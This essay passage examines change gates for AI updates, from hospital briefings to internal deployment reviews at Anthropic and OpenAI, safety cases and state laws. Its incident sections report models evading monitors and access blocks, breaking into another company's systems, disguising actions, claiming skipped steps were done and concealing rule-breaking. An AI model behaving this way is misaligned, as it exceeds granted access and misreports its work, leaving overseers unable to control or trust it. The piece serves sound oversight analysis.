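Recording acknowledgements is still useful, because the hospital can see whom it has failed to reach and investigators can use the record after an accident. But the hospital may treat the record as proof that its doctors are ready, and blame a doctor who tapped the banner for a mistake she had no practice in avoiding.

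The hospital could check competence quickly by showing each doctor five past cases with the new version's recommendations, including two in which it wrongly recommends monitoring a patient over 75. A doctor who accepts both has read the notice but not learned to act on it. In the invented figures, the new version misses 14 of every 100 older patients who need a transfer, up from 10. A doctor who used to catch eight of the 10 would now have to catch 12 of the 14 to keep her patients as safe as before.

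The hospital can also watch what doctors do after the update. Caputo suggests that agencies audit a random sample of officials' responses to AI recommendations and track how often each official overrides the system. He wants to find officials who approve everything, but a hospital could use the same records to check whether a briefing worked. If doctors override "monitor" recommendations for older patients no more often than before, the briefing probably had little effect.

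Checking every doctor after every update would take too much time. If the exercise took ten minutes, a hospital with 200 doctors would spend about 33 hours of their time on each update. The hospital could instead use two thresholds. A change above the lower one would require a notice, and a change above the higher one would require practice before the new version goes live. The higher threshold would act as a change gate only if the hospital's contract allowed it to keep the old version until its doctors had finished practicing.

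## Gates inside AI developers

Internal deployment needs its own change gate, because a model can do damage inside the developer's company, or reach outside it, before any customer has used it. A hospital can refuse an update only after its supplier offers one. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the new version for weeks to write code and run experiments, often giving it access to the company's internal systems.

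The overseers at this stage are the developer's safety, security and monitoring staff. They can stop a model faster than anyone else, but only if they know it is running and what to watch for.

### Who approves a model

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve published policies on managing the most serious risks. The table shows who does what under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

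| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the evidence | Staff experts write a Risk Report | Staff write reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Advise | Other staff and usually outside experts comment | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation |
| Decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its members | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

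At Anthropic, the two people who decide both work for the company, and one of them is also responsible for its revenue. The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks competitors already create.

OpenAI's board committee has more power over releases. OpenAI (2025) said in February that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The company has been rewriting its framework since August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research in a sealed environment to use by employees, and another before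 release. It adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how many internal deployments the group sees.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than any it has publicly analysed. If employees started using a model on 1 March and Anthropic made this determination on 20 March, the analysis would be due on 19 April, seven weeks after the first use.

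The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy such a model internally and assess whether that decision still looks reasonable. Like the nuclear plants' reports to their regulator, this review can improve later decisions but comes too late to change the one it examines.

### When monitoring staff find out

Anthropic's policy requires the company to share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It doesn't require anyone to brief the monitoring staff before a new model goes into internal use. In practice, some safety staff learn about the model early because they test it.

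OpenAI's monitoring starts during training. Under rules it described in August 2026, automated monitors examine how a model uses its tools, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, it goes to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the rules cover training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

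The staff have since responded faster. When a model in training got past a block on internet access in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to a Chinese news report from November, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

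OpenAI also replayed the records of its worst incident, in July, when agents in a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sealed environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after studying this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen.

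An alert also doesn't replace a briefing, because the person on call still has to judge the alert by what she expects of the model. OpenAI's earlier models generally stopped trying when they hit a security restriction, but a newer one, built to work alone for long periods, often kept looking for a way around it. Someone used to the earlier models might have seen a blocked request and assumed that the danger had passed.

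Automated monitors can fall behind in the same way. In tests before wide internal use, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. A monitor that worked well on the old model may therefore miss more on the new one. The people who run the monitor need to know this and test the monitor on the new version before hundreds of colleagues start using that version.

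### The test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before their first release. Microsoft later wrote that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge or the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The magazine's journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays the magazine's claims.

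Microsoft's earlier public statements neither confirm nor rule out this account. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Futurism's *Beta Busted* found that people in India were complaining about the chatbot's behaviour by late November 2022, more than two months before its launch in Western countries. A test that began with older models in 2020 could have moved to GPT-4 two years later. The board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in 2023, as Microsoft's description implies, but after Indian users had tried it.

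If *The New Yorker* is right, the joint board failed because Microsoft could switch the model on without the board's approval. The partners could have prevented this by keeping the model off Bing's servers until the board had recorded its approval. xAI had a similar weakness in 2025, when someone bypassed its review of changes to Grok's instructions.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic added for that model in February 2026. The company added it because training had shown a large jump in ability, and it worried that the model might damage its internal systems. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the tools in which models act on their own.

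Specialists in alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen checks at once. They replayed a week of requests from Anthropic's programmers, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They also found that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped. They found no sign of a consistent harmful goal and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block, and wider internal use began on 24 February.

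The review missed the worst behaviour. In the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. The model gained access to resources that the company had withheld, disrupted other people's work and, in rare cases, tried to conceal that it had broken a rule. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them.

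A longer review might not have helped much. When monitoring its programming assistant, Anthropic found clear cases of concealment in fewer than one in a million sessions. By the formula for staged rollouts, reviewers would need to examine about 3 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one. They could find such cases sooner by constructing situations that give the model an incentive to hide something, but the long working sessions in which the concealment occurred are hard to imitate in automated tests.

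Keeping the test group small at any such gate limits the damage, but it also limits the variety of work the model is tested on. Anthropic concluded that the review was still worth having and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on an earlier version and more tests inside the tools its staff use. It later retrained the model with these faults in mind. When it gave the final version to outside partners, it warned them not to use it where a reckless action would be hard to reverse, a warning its own staff could not have had in February.

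### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI withdrew access to one model after its employees had begun using it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which was built to work on one problem for hours or days. A limited group of employees was using it under monitoring when it began to take actions that OpenAI's tests had never covered. It got round restrictions on outside access, and in one case it disguised what it was doing to get past an automatic check. OpenAI's account doesn't name the person or committee that decided to withdraw access.

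The company made four changes before restoring limited access:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it, because each step may look harmless alone.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is a reasonable test of whether the known faults would recur but, as with the Hugging Face replay, it gives weaker evidence about new faults. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always behave the same way when a situation is repeated. By 20 July, several weeks after access resumed, the company had seen no serious attempt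 to get round the safeguards.

The new monitor makes each employee an overseer. When it pauses a session, it prompts the user to review what happened, and she can let the model continue if she thinks the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. Until that tuning is finished, a busy researcher may learn that most pauses are false alarms and start approving them without checking. Showing her two or three real incidents before she gets access would take a few minutes and give her examples to compare a pause with.

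### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Most of these gates delayed a model or narrowed its use, but OpenAI gave up the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In its November account, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

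The decision followed several pauses. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the model in training reached the internet on 20 September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

These decisions are the best evidence that a developer's own gate can block a model even when doing so is expensive. The British firms' change boards that approved everything for a year provide no such evidence. But outsiders can't tell how clear the test results were, or whether OpenAI would have decided the same way with less news coverage of its models' behaviour, which had been in the news for two months by September.

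### Safety cases before further training

On the day of the news about Astra, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a gate at an earlier point. It argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

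The proposal would work as follows, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The team that wants to train the model argues that its training methods, its sealed environment and its monitoring make the run safe enough.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it.
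3. Senior reviewers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, examine the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that undermines the safety case, a prepared plan pauses every run that relies on it.

Whoever writes the dissent report has the job of disagreeing, which Kletz tried to achieve at ICI by having two or three people fill in the form together. Giving each reviewer a veto also helps. If three reviewers would each wrongly pass half of all dangerous runs, and they judged independently, only one dangerous run in eight would get past all three. But if each also wrongly rejected 10% of safe runs, together they would block about 27% of them. Colleagues who read the same documents and share the same deadline don't judge independently,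 so more than one in eight dangerous runs would get through.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. The November account added safety reviews for those stages and listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced. Google DeepMind had already announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety-case reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

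### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. "Deploy" here means giving access to people outside the company, so a version that only employees use doesn't trigger the report. For internal use, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency office every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, a model could be in internal use for most of that period before officials read about it.

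New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. According to the summary in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months under these rules whether its reports on such models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if connecting the model to new tools increases the risk. The second condition is useful because it covers changes outside the model.

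Developers still have some room to decide how far the rules apply inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the Californian law and the EU code, covers models it has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. The risk with internal models is that they get round oversight. For each model covered, OpenAI records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. OpenAI included this record in the framework to justify its decisions, but it would also be very useful to monitoring staff on the first day of internal use.

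None of the three specifically requires a developer to brief or train its monitoring staff before a changed model runs. They mainly cover what the company tells the public and officials. A developer could publish its report on time without telling the on-call engineer about the change beforehand. Chemical plants, by contrast, are legally required to inform and train their operators before starting up a changed process.

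### Who should be able to refuse

Developers want gates they can adjust, partly because their tests go out of date. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's clearest tests that they could no longer measure its capabilities, and the company had to rely more on trends and its employees' impressions. Strict schedules can also make evaluations worse. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of policy changes that it finished a set of evaluations three days late in 2024 because the extra time improved them. It then lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

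OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer has to learn from limited, monitored use. Its experience with the long-running model supports this, because tests missed behaviour that employees later encountered. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Fortune (2025) that gradual release may expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fixed it. The risk depends on what the model can reach. A fault in a sealed environment harms nobody outside it, but the long-running model posted material on a public website during internal use.

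Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who never boarded it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, which quotes him, also warns that a faulty model could subtly distort the research meant to reveal its faults, because developers increasingly use models to build and monitor the next ones.

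Competition is the hardest part of change control for AI developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It therefore promises in its policy to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that the model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy to say it would consider releasing a model it rated a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune (2025) reported that the change divided safety experts, though some praised the company for publishing its policy at all.

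The argument may justify continuing to develop models in a race, but it doesn't justify skipping a day of testing or a ten-minute briefing, since such short delays would hardly affect the company's position. It also shows why critics don't want a developer to clear its own changes, since the people deciding know what the company would lose if they refused. In 2024, Windows Central reported an insider's complaint that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o before the safety tests began. OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company "didn't cut corners".

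Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic has also given its Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, but it doesn't let those reviewers block a model.

OpenAI began a trial of outside scrutiny on 16 November 2026 by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether models have tried to work against their developers during internal use, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed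 the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

Requiring outside approval of every internal version would be difficult, because developers produce new versions constantly and few people outside the companies could judge them in time. A workable arrangement would let developers choose the tests and give outsiders a veto over a few large steps, such as the first wide internal use of a much more capable model. Outsiders could also check a random sample of the smaller decisions.

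The developer could meanwhile require its monitoring team's consent for every internal deployment. Before other employees get access, the team would confirm that its staff know how the new version differs from the old one and that its monitors catch a set of planted violations. The head of monitoring should be able to withhold consent without asking the people waiting for the model. Much of this would fit into a 24-hour review like the one Anthropic already plans to repeat.
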